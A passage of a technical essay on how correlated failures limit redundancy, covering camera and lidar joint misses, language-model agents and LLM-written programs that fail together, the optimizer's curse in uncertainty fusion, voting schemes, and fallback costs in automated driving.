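Berk et al. (2018) listed the statistical dependence of errors between sensor technologies among the problems not yet fully solved. Large counts for cameras and lidar now exist. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only network and a lidar-only network on the same recorded drives and noted which of them detected each of 187,544 labelled objects in the nuScenes dataset. The product and the correlation in the table follow from their counts.

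| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Product | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The two sensors do not fail independently, but close to the car their failures overlap much less than those of two networks that see the same images. Part of the overall correlation of 0.40 between the sensors' failures comes from distance, which makes objects harder for both sensors. The correlation is lower within three of the four distance bands, as the Eckhardt and Lee model predicts when a measured condition accounts for some of the difficulty.

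The product is nevertheless least accurate at close range, where both sensors miss an object 1.8 times as often as it predicts, compared with 1.2 times beyond 50 metres. Misses are rarer near the car, so even a weak correlation increases joint misses by a larger proportion. If a correlation of 0.16 persisted between two sensors that each failed once in 10,000 cases, joint failures would be about 1,600 times as common as the product predicts. Nobody knows whether it would persist, because such reliable sensors may fail for different reasons.

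The miss rates are high partly because the test is strict. A detection counts only if its outline, seen from above, sufficiently overlaps the labelled one, so a camera detection that misjudges a pedestrian's distance can still count as a miss. The labels also cover distant and partly hidden objects that may not matter for driving. Cao and colleagues did not study false detections or the effect of weather, and they left radar for later work. As of December 2026, no comparable count of joint failures appears to include radar.

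Recorded drives may also contain few of the faults that affect several sensors at once. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort sensor faults into five groups: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. They note that public datasets on difficult driving conditions mainly cover weather. They also review studies of how temperature changes disturb the calibration of lidar and of radar, so one hot day could impair both. Vibration and heat can also shift sensors relative to one another. Two accurate sensors can report the same car in different places if their clocks drift apart. Using sensors that work on different physical principles offers little protection against such faults.

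### Successive frames

Errors also persist across successive frames from one sensor, as the traffic-sign experiment showed. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes this persistence to lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In its example, a lidar detector misses a distant car ahead for three time steps in a row.

The tracker in that work gives each object a hidden yes-or-no state, "detectable", which usually carries over from one frame to the next. The tracker then treats several misses in a row as one undetectable object rather than as separate pieces of evidence that nothing is there. Ordinary trackers assume that misses are independent, which corresponds to drawing this state anew in every frame.

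How long errors persist depends on their cause. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes effects that last a few seconds, such as a gust of rain, a low sun or an object that reflects poorly, from weather that lasts minutes or hours. Waiting for more frames can help with the brief effects, but not with fog that lasts an hour.

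### Language models that check one another

Language models allow a more controlled test, because researchers can replace one component and leave the rest unchanged. In the largest experiment, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, two AI agents worked in sequence on each of 18,000 tasks, and ordinary program code checked whether each agent had followed the rules. The retail and finance tasks included adding up an order and applying a refund policy.

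The first agent always used the model Mistral Small 24B. The second used the same model in 6,000 tasks, a smaller model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the rest.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Product | Both, as share of tasks with a failure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
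| Same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.5% | 131 |
| Different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.5% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It equals one if the two agents fail independently. Unlike the share of joint failures in the previous column, it does not drop merely because one agent is worse than the other. The smaller model from the same vendor often failed alone, which lowered its share without making its errors any more independent.

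Using a different model substantially reduced the association between failures. Once the models differed, using a different vendor made no further measurable difference, since the gap between 131 and 107 is within the margin of error. Even the pair from different vendors failed together at more than twice the rate given by multiplying their individual failure rates.

The second agent may have failed because it received the first one's work, so Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran agents side by side, with no access to one another's output. They again found strong dependence. The weakest association in any of these tests had an odds ratio of about 18. In one arrangement, two of the three agents always used the same model while the third agent's model varied. The association between those two did not change measurably, which suggests that changing the model caused the differences elsewhere.

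The figures combine six types of task. If one type was difficult for every model, that alone would make the models fail together, as hard inputs do in the Eckhardt and Lee model. An uncertainty estimate that accounted for the type of task might remove part of the dependence.

Failures were rare in a smaller test that used the stronger model Grok 4.5 as the first agent. The first agent failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks and the second on 113. If the failures were independent, both agents would be expected to fail on about two tasks, but the second agent failed on all 33 tasks that the first had failed, about 17 times as many. This test used the sequential arrangement, so some of these failures probably passed from the first agent to the second.

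### Programs written by language models

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to five agent systems with 23 underlying models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case entry test. In a run of a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

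That comparison understates the dependence because most of the 115 expected joint failures are chance overlaps with one poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. The Pascal programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with an expected 2.7.

Most of the overlap came from one misunderstanding. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in several agent systems.

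The published totals fit a simple pattern in which 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Under this pattern, a vote of three programs fails on those inputs whenever at least two of its members are among the 18. If their failures were independent, a vote among three of the 18 would fail about once in two million inputs, but here it fails 419 times in one million.

Ron and colleagues still conclude that voting is useful. It protects well against unusual mistakes but hardly at all against common ones. They tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for voting groups. Much of that improvement comes from outvoting the one poor program, which accounts for 218 of the 387. The share with no observed failures rose less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

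Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers kept the programs that passed three basic tests and compared every pair on further tests. On average, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and 71.8% did so on extreme inputs such as the largest allowed values.

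They also measured how much this dependence reduces the benefit of a majority vote. A single program was fully correct with probability 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a vote of three programs and 0.91 for a vote of five. The table shows what share of the improvement expected under independence the votes achieved.

| Members of the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
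| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing programming languages helped less than mixing models, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The best pair of models reached 0.97, below the 0.98 of the best single model, the open-weight GPT-OSS.

The expected improvement is calculated as if all tests of one kind were equally difficult, so a test that every model fails counts as evidence of dependence. Voting on the models' outputs still gives the wrong answer on those tests, but a good uncertainty estimate could show that some of them are hard.

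Counting joint failures can also miss a shared cause. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs that failed on different tests often contained the same error. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall totals instead of the layout of a grid. Such programs could fail together if the inputs changed.

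### What partial independence is worth

A second component may still be worth having despite these measurements. In the data from Cao and colleagues, lidar misses 15.6% of objects within ten metres, but only 5.2% are missed by both lidar and camera. A car that reacts when either sensor detects an object would avoid two thirds of lidar's misses, but it would also have more false alarms.

Correlation between failures limits this benefit, however reliable the components are. If two components each fail with probability u and their failures have correlation ρ, adding the second divides the probability of a complete miss by 1/(u + ρ(1 − u)), which approaches 1/ρ as u becomes small. With a correlation of 0.16, this factor never exceeds about six. Multiplying the two failure probabilities instead gives a factor of 1/u, which grows without limit as u shrinks and is 10,000 for components that each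 fail once in 10,000 cases.

A stronger reply is that results from copies of one model are weak evidence about sensors that work on different physical principles. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared three camera-based and three lidar-based pedestrian detectors. Performance depended more on distance and apparent size for the camera-based detectors, and more on the pedestrian's speed and other attributes for the lidar-based ones. Cao and colleagues similarly found that cameras alone detected 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. These differences should make the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula smaller.

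The measured joint failure rates partly support this reply. They lie between the naive and opportune estimates, closer to one or the other depending on what the components share.

| Components | Naive estimate | Both fail | Opportune estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar, under 10 m | 2.9% | 5.2% | 15.6% |
| Two agents with the same model | 14.6% | 36.3% | 37.2% |

For camera and lidar, multiplying gives a figure that is too low by a factor of 1.8, and taking the lowest gives a figure that is too high by a factor of three. The table gives average rates for whole groups of cases, so better estimates for single inputs could change the comparison.

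Mobileye's argument for testing channels separately depends on their failures being almost independent. In a simulated example with a majority vote among sensors, Berk, Kroll and colleagues found that a manageable amount of driving could demonstrate reliability if errors were only weakly dependent. But for two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, a correlation of 0.0001 doubles the rate of joint failure. The correlation measured between camera and lidar at close range is more than a thousand times higher, although it was measured on single frames and with much less reliable detectors.

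### The measurement that would justify multiplying

Defenders can also reply that engineers need not assume independence, because they can measure dependence. Naive fusion for single inputs needs a particular measurement. Testers should run both components on the same labelled cases, group the cases by their pair of estimates, and count how often both components are wrong in each group. Dividing an upper confidence limit on that rate by the product u₁u₂ gives

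c = upper limit on P(both wrong | u₁, u₂) / (u₁u₂).

The factor c is the same kind of factor that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limit in their definition of approximate independence, but it applies to groups of cases with the same estimates instead of to average failure rates. Multiplying the estimates is a justified way to estimate joint failure if c is at most one in every group. If c is somewhat higher, the system can multiply the product by c.

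Suppose both components give u = 0.1 in 1,000 independent test cases, and both are wrong in ten of them. The observed rate of joint failure is 0.01, which equals the product of the two estimates. The upper limit on that rate at 95% confidence is about 0.017, so c, the ratio of the limit to the product, is 1.7. A system that switches to a fallback when its estimated failure probability exceeds 0.02 could accept these cases if it fails only when both components fail. For a majority vote, testers would have to count the cases in which the majority is wrong.

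Joint failures need to be counted separately for the groups with the lowest estimates. Suppose another 1,000 cases have u = 0.01 for both components, and both fail in four of them. Across all 2,000 cases, there are 14 joint failures against an expected 10.1, which looks almost acceptable. But in the second group, joint failures are 40 times as common as the product predicts. Gottschalk and colleagues' results suggest that testers should expect this problem where the estimates are lowest.

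Carmakers would like to collect such evidence from ordinary driving, without labelling every scene. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* describes a method that infers each sensor's reliability by comparing it with the others, and tests it on real data with high-resolution lidar and human labels as a reference. But if all the sensors miss the same object, comparing them doesn't reveal the miss, so counting joint misses still requires some drives with an independent reference. If testers have only pairs of sensors on separate vehicles, they can apply the linear-programming bound to those partial counts.

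The amount of data ultimately limits how well independence can be tested, as it limits learned fusion. A few thousand independent cases are enough to test a product of failure probabilities of around 0.01, but counting very rare joint failures takes as much data as testing the whole system directly.

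## How overconfidence and excess caution trade against each other

Engineers who cannot measure how often their components fail together can still choose how cautious the combined estimate should be. Opportune and worst-case fusion are the two ends of one scale. Sort the n estimates from lowest to highest and take the k-th. With k = 1 this is opportune fusion, and with k = n it is worst-case fusion. With five components, k = 3 gives the median. (Naive fusion is off the scale, because the product is never above the lowest estimate.)

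Suppose five components all estimate the same error probability. Each estimate is far too low on 5% of inputs and far too high on 10%, independently of the others. The k-th lowest estimate is far too low if at least k of the five are, and far too high if at least 6 − k of them are. The binomial formula gives the probability of each case.

| Estimate used | Far too low | Far too high |
|---|---|---|
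| Lowest (k = 1) | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| Second lowest | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Median (k = 3) | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| Second highest | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| Highest (k = 5) | 0.00003% | 41% |

Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the lowest and highest estimates. Using the second lowest estimate instead of the lowest removes nine tenths of the underestimates and adds hardly any overestimates. Using the highest instead of the second highest removes three underestimates per 100,000 inputs but makes overestimates five times as common.

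The calculation assumes that all five estimates concern the same probability, which is roughly true of several wrappers around one component. The calculation doesn't suit sensors that really differ. If fog leaves a radar with u = 0.02, a camera with 0.40 and a lidar with 0.45, the median is 0.40, and the system would treat a good radar reading as unreliable because fog impairs the other two sensors.

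### The effect of shared causes

Independence matters as much here as it does for multiplying. Suppose half of each component's underestimates (2.5% of inputs) have a cause that affects all five estimates at once, such as dirt that no wrapper measures. Suppose half of the overestimates (5% of inputs) also have a shared cause, and the remaining errors of both kinds are independent.

| Estimate used | Too low: independent | Too low: half shared | Too low: all shared | Too high: independent | Too high: half shared | Too high: all shared |
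|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 22.6% | 14.4% | 5% | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |
| Median | 0.12% | 2.5% | 5% | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| Highest | 0.00003% | 2.5% | 5% | 41% | 27.5% | 10% |

No choice of k can reduce the rate of overconfidence below the part caused by shared errors. Once half the errors are shared, taking the highest estimate protects against overconfidence almost no better than taking the median, but the result is too high more than five times as often. Shared causes therefore weaken the case for taking the highest estimate, even though they are usually a reason for caution.

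### Why the lowest estimate is too low on average

Small random errors in the estimates also make the lowest one too low on average. If ten estimates are each right on average, the lowest will usually be one whose error happened to be negative. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, describing how people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value are disappointed on average. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gives the version for a minimum, in which the lowest estimated cost understates the true cost.

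The bias is easy to calculate if the noise follows a bell curve and the true values are equal. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures of 0.56 standard deviations for two estimates, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. If the true error probability is 0.10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest of ten estimates averages 0.069 and the highest averages 0.131. The median has no bias because the noise is symmetric.

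The proof needs no bell curve. Let pᵢ be the true error probability of component i and uᵢ its estimate. Let s be the component with the lowest estimate and b the one that is truly best. Then uₛ ≤ u_b, because s has the lowest estimate, and p_b ≤ pₛ, because b is the best. It follows that

uₛ − pₛ ≤ u_b − p_b.

The right side averages zero because b does not depend on the noise and its estimate is unbiased. The left side, the error in the estimate that opportune fusion uses, must therefore average zero or less.

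The bias shrinks when the components differ clearly, because the choice then depends more on real differences than on luck. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes a mistake in their original simulation and shows that the bias shrinks more slowly than they first thought. For three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, the bias is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 originally reported. It falls to 0.21 with a spacing of two and 0.07 with a spacing of three. The effect is negligible when choosing between a camera and a radar in thick fog, but not when choosing among ten similar frames.

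Positive correlation between the errors in the estimates also reduces the bias. In Smith and Winkler's example, two estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If they are independent, at least one is too low 75% of the time, so the lower one is biased. If they always err in the same direction, the lower one is too low only half the time and is right on average. Similarly, in an uncertainty wrapper, ten frames that fall in the same leaf of the decision tree all get the same u, with the same error, so taking the lowest changes nothing. It does harm only when the frames fall in different leaves.

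*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that when organisations use a fitted model both to choose a policy and to predict its benefits, the predictions can be far too optimistic, even if the model is accurate and well calibrated and the analysts split their data into separate samples.

### Repairing the selection effect

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move every estimate toward the average before comparing them. Suppose the true error probabilities vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the noise in the estimates has the same standard deviation. Half of the variance in the estimates is then noise, so the best guess lies halfway between an estimate and 0.10, and an estimate of 0.06 becomes 0.08. After this correction the lowest estimate is no longer biased, because each corrected value is already right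 on average given all the estimates, and choosing the lowest uses no other information.

Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions are supposed to come from. Builders of uncertainty wrappers can partly answer this from how error rates vary between the leaves of their decision tree, but those rates are reliable only insofar as the calibration data match actual driving conditions.

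Other corrections use no prior distribution. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several of them for experiments in which a company tests a few treatments and adopts the best. Cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to pick the winner and another to estimate its value, removed the bias best when the treatments were similar. The uncorrected estimate did best when one treatment was clearly better. Corrections also tend to add noise, so an estimate can become less biased but also less precise.

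Uncertainty wrappers already provide some protection against overconfidence, because each u is an upper bound. If the noise is normally distributed, a bound at 99.9% confidence lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the estimate. The lowest of ten such bounds is still about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value on average, which helps explain why opportune fusion was mostly underconfident on traffic signs.

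The original confidence level no longer holds after the selection, though. Each bound has a 0.1% chance of being too low, so ten bounds have up to a 1% chance that at least one is, and together they guarantee only 99%. If the bounds are independent, this rises only to 99.004%. To guarantee 99.9% for all ten, builders must set each at 99.99%, which raises u from 0.034 to 0.045 for a leaf with 200 error-free cases.

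The same counting works for any k. If n bounds each fail with probability α, the average number of failures is nα. The k-th lowest bound is too low only if at least k of them fail, so

P(k-th lowest bound is too low) ≤ nα/k,

however the failures are related. For ten bounds at 99.9%, the limit is 1% for the lowest, 0.2% for the fifth lowest and 0.1% for the highest. Builders can therefore use any position on the scale and keep the original guarantee by replacing α with αk/n.

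Builders can also correct for all the leaves at once, because the tree has a fixed number of them. For a tree with 256 leaves, they set the failure probability for each leaf to 0.001/256. This raises the bound for 200 error-free cases to 0.060, less than twice the original. The lowest estimate is then safe from this kind of bad luck however many frames the car takes.

Stricter bounds account only for chance errors in the calibration data. Neither stricter bounds nor more data would help the camera described earlier, whose wrapper ignores rain, because its u = 0.10 is already correct on average.

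### How often estimates are too low in practice

The 5% and 10% in the opening example are assumptions, and measured rates are scarce. In the traffic-sign experiment, the standard wrapper's overconfidence component was 0.000007 for single frames but rose to 0.000039 when Groß and colleagues applied the same estimates to the majority vote. Even a small change of task can therefore make good estimates more overconfident.

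Both figures are tiny, but the test conditions matched the calibration conditions. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of how often wrappers become overconfident when conditions change. Rahaman and Thiery found that neural networks without a wrapper become more overconfident on unfamiliar images.

The right position on the scale depends heavily on this missing number. Suppose a new kind of road raises the chance that each of the five estimates is far too low from 5% to 30%, still independently. The lowest is then far too low on 83% of inputs, the median on 16% and the highest on 0.2%. If the chance for each estimate rises to 60%, the median is far too low on 68% of inputs, compared with 60% for a single estimate.

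This is a better argument for worst-case fusion than anything in the first table. It is limited, though, because a change of conditions affects all the wrappers and may make their estimates wrong in the same way.

### When the system falls back

Suppose the car falls back whenever the fused uncertainty exceeds a limit. Worst-case fusion triggers the fallback if any component's u exceeds that limit, while opportune fusion triggers it only if all of them do. In general, using the k-th lowest estimate from n components triggers the fallback when at least n − k + 1 of the estimates exceed the limit.

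If each component is unsure on 10% of inputs, independently, the system operates normally for the following shares of the time.

| Components | Highest estimate | Median | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 99% | 99.999% |
| 9 | 39% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

With ten components, worst-case fusion leaves the system operating only 35% of the time. For the system to operate 99% of the time, each component could be unsure on no more than one input in 1,000. Each sensor added to make a car safer would therefore make the car less usable.

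The system can operate much more often if it tolerates one or two unsure components. With ten components, it operates 74% of the time if it tolerates one and 93% if it tolerates two. Worst-case fusion also loses less operating time when components are unsure for shared reasons. If half of the unsure cases affect all ten components together, it operates 55% of the time. If all of them do, the system operates 90% of the time under every rule.

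These figures measure only availability. A component may report low confidence for a good reason, and a rule that overrides it will sometimes be wrong.

### Voting in industrial safety systems

Designers of chemical plants and reactors have long faced this choice. Several sensors measure a pressure or temperature, and in an "M-out-of-N" scheme, the plant shuts down if at least M of the N sensors report danger. If "unsure" counts as a report of danger, each such scheme is a point on the k scale, with k = N − M + 1.

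Suppose each sensor misses a real danger with probability 0.05 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.10, independently of the others.

| Scheme | Equivalent fusion rule | Missed danger | False shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | – | 5% | 10% |
| One-out-of-two | Highest of two | 0.25% | 19% |
| Two-out-of-two | Lowest of two | 9.75% | 1% |
| Two-out-of-three | Median of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
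| Two-out-of-four | Second highest of four | 0.05% | 5.2% |

Adding a second sensor always makes either overconfidence or excess caution more common. Both can be reduced only with at least three sensors, which is why two-out-of-three voting is attractive.

Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022), in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, compared such schemes for the sensors and processors of a self-driving car. They calculated how long each design would keep working if parts broke down at random and nobody repaired them. Designs that need only one working part lasted longest, and designs that need all of them failed soonest. They still rejected both kinds, because neither can identify the faulty part when two disagree. A majority vote can identify the part that disagrees with the others, which can then be switched off.

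They favour majority schemes and recommend that carmakers look more closely at two-out-of-four, which is established in spacecraft and nuclear power plants. One reason is that two-out-of-three loses its advantage as parts age, because it is more reliable than a single part only while each part still works with probability above one half. Two-out-of-four keeps that advantage until the probability falls to about 23%. Their model covers hardware breakdowns but gives no figures for false shutdowns, and it assumes that parts fail independently, so it supports the ordering of the schemes more than any particular number.

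### What caution costs in a platoon

A simulation by Groß and colleagues measures how many metres caution adds to the gap between vehicles. As in the earlier example, a car must keep a safe gap from the one ahead, but now both are in a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together at the same speed, in this case between 60 and 80 km/h. Without an estimate of the leader's friction coefficient, the follower must assume the highest possible value, 1.1.

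The researchers compared four ways of using an uncertain estimate. Two pass a single friction value to the checking unit described at the beginning, with 1.1 as the fallback. The component first adds a margin to its prediction so that the fallback doesn't constantly replace it. A larger margin lowers u and makes the fallback rarer, but it also lengthens the gap whenever the car uses the value, so the researchers searched for the margin with the shortest average gap. The other two methods receive the uncertainty of every possible friction value and pick the lowest value whose uncertainty is within the limit.

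Each method has two versions. One has a fixed limit on uncertainty, and the other allows 10⁻⁵ while a human driver is supervising, which was half the time, and 10⁻⁶ otherwise. The table gives the average required gap for reaction times of 0.1 seconds (an automated system) and 0.8 seconds (similar to a human).

| Friction value used | Gap, 0.1 s | Gap, 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest possible | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
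| Estimate with one average uncertainty for all situations | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Single value or fallback, fixed limit | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Single value or fallback, adaptive limit | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Lowest acceptable value, fixed limit | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Lowest acceptable value, adaptive limit | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best method shortens the gap by 4.31 metres in both columns, because the leader's friction affects only the leader's braking distance. That is 29% of the short gap and 13% of the long one. The value of less caution therefore depends on how well the rest of the system performs. It is relatively small for a slow-reacting car, because other factors account for most of its gap.

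Nearly half of the saving comes from replacing the all-or-nothing fallback with a graded one. If a component's uncertainty estimate is slightly too high, a graded system uses a slightly higher friction value, while an all-or-nothing system jumps straight to 1.1. The looser limit under supervision saved only another 0.27 metres. It allowed ten times the uncertainty for half the time, so estimates that were always ten times too high would reduce a graded system's saving by roughly half a metre. Excess caution in the fusion rule therefore does much less harm when the fallback is graded.

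The estimate sometimes brought no benefit. For example, with a true friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the prediction, the required margin raised the value to the maximum anyway. Very accurate predictions gave short gaps whatever the limit was. The limit, and by extension the fusion rule, matters most for moderately accurate components.

Groß and colleagues assumed all the distributions in the simulation, including the number of snowy days and the bell-shaped prediction errors. Only one component in the simulation estimated the friction. They list the dependence between the uncertainties of different components, and between those of successive time steps, as an unsolved problem.

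### Unnecessary braking on real roads

Cars in real traffic sometimes react to dangers that aren't there. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla cars that slowed down suddenly for no visible reason, which drivers called phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints among an estimated 416,000 vehicles. The investigation closed in June 2026, and the final report, also titled *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 vehicles.

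A car on a fast road typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds. Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. Reports had fallen to 19 in 2025, after software updates in early 2022.

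Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That would fit the voting table if the radar had been able to overrule a false detection by the camera, but NHTSA does not establish the cause. These were also false detections by a driver-assistance system rather than deliberate fallbacks under high uncertainty, though the physical result is the same. When a car loses 15 miles per hour in two seconds, the gap to a follower at constant speed shrinks by about seven metres.

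Regulators have to weigh missed hazards against false alarms. A US rule will require new cars to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians at speeds of up to 90 miles per hour. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying the rule by two years, to September 2031 for large manufacturers. According to its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (2026), 2025 models in preliminary tests could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. In the same announcement, NHTSA asks for data on false braking and on the risks of unexpected braking. A carmaker could miss fewer hazards by having its cars brake on weaker evidence, but this would cause more false alarms.

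### When the fallback is dangerous

How safe it is for a car to stop depends on where it is and how many other cars also stop. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several of Waymo's driverless taxis could not get through flooded streets during a storm in San Francisco in November 2026 and caused traffic jams. The company temporarily paused its service. The report does not connect the stops to a fusion rule, but it shows that one shared cause can stop many vehicles at once, so a fallback that is harmless for one car may not be harmless for a fleet.

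Constant caution can also mislead other people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car that assumes the worst about everything it cannot see. When following another vehicle on a motorway, it would have to allow for a stationary car hidden just in front of that vehicle. At 30 metres per second, even with very strong brakes, it would need a gap of 45 metres, which is more than drivers commonly leave. At a junction with a blocked view, it could never pull out, because a fast enough car might always be approaching. They argue that such driving would confuse human drivers and block traffic, and they let the car rule out unreasonable cases, such as hidden vehicles travelling above a set speed.

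A default value can be safe for one purpose and dangerous for another. In a platoon, assuming a friction coefficient of 1.1 for the leader is cautious because it gives the leader a short braking distance, which requires a larger gap behind it. The same assumption about the follower would underestimate its stopping distance and make the gap too small. A system that uses one friction estimate for both cars therefore needs a separate fallback and uncertainty for each.

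### Setting the limit and k

The costs of the two errors determine the limit directly if the fused uncertainty is calibrated. Let A be the average harm from acting on a wrong output and B the average harm from a fallback. Acting costs uA on average, so the system should act if uA is less than B, which gives a limit of

t = B/A.

Suppose a wrong output leads to a crash one time in 100, and sudden braking leads to an equally serious crash one time in 100,000. The two risks are equal when u, the probability that the output is wrong, is 0.001, so that is the limit above which the car should brake. A stricter limit would cause more crashes. For example, it could make the car brake at u = 0.0005, where braking causes ten crashes per million cases and acting on the output causes five.

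B and A both change with the situation. The limit should be lower on an empty road, where braking is less dangerous than in front of a lorry, and can be higher at walking pace, where a wrong output does less damage. Groß and colleagues recommend adaptive limits for this reason, but point to a warning in ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics. If designers divide driving into many narrow situations, each can look harmless, and the safety requirements can end up too low.

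A limit set this way already accounts for how much worse a crash is than a delay, so worst-case fusion counts that difference twice. If the true uncertainty is 0.0005 and the highest estimate is 0.002, the car brakes even though acting would have been safer. Where builders can calibrate the fused estimate, they should put the caution into the limit and choose the fusion rule that best predicts errors.

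If they cannot calibrate it, some of the caution has to come from the choice of k. Raising k by one removes the underestimates in which exactly k components are too low and adds the overestimates in which exactly n − k are too high. This is worthwhile if the underestimates removed would do more harm in total than the overestimates added. For the five components in the opening example, this gives the following choices.

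| Cost of an underestimate, relative to an overestimate | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.002 | Lowest |
| 0.002 to 0.38 | Second lowest |
| 0.38 to 65 | Median |
| 65 to 11,000 | Second highest |
| More than 11,000 | Highest |

An underestimate does harm only on inputs that are actually dangerous, and an overestimate only on the others, so if one input in 100 is dangerous, the ratios in the table rise about a hundredfold. Safety engineers may well consider a missed pedestrian 11,000 times worse than an unnecessary stop, but at that rate of dangerous inputs the highest estimate is the best choice only above a ratio of about a million. Shared causes of error also raise the boundaries. If half of the errors are shared, the boundary between the median and the second highest rises from 65 to about 140, and the last boundary, above which the highest estimate is best, rises from 11,000 to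 nearly 100,000. Frequent overconfidence lowers the boundaries.

With enough labelled cases, testers can skip these assumptions. They can try every combination of k and limit, add A for each wrong output that the system accepts and B for each fallback, and keep the combination with the lowest total. That total will be too low on average, because they picked the lowest of many noisy results, so they need fresh cases to evaluate the chosen combination without this bias.
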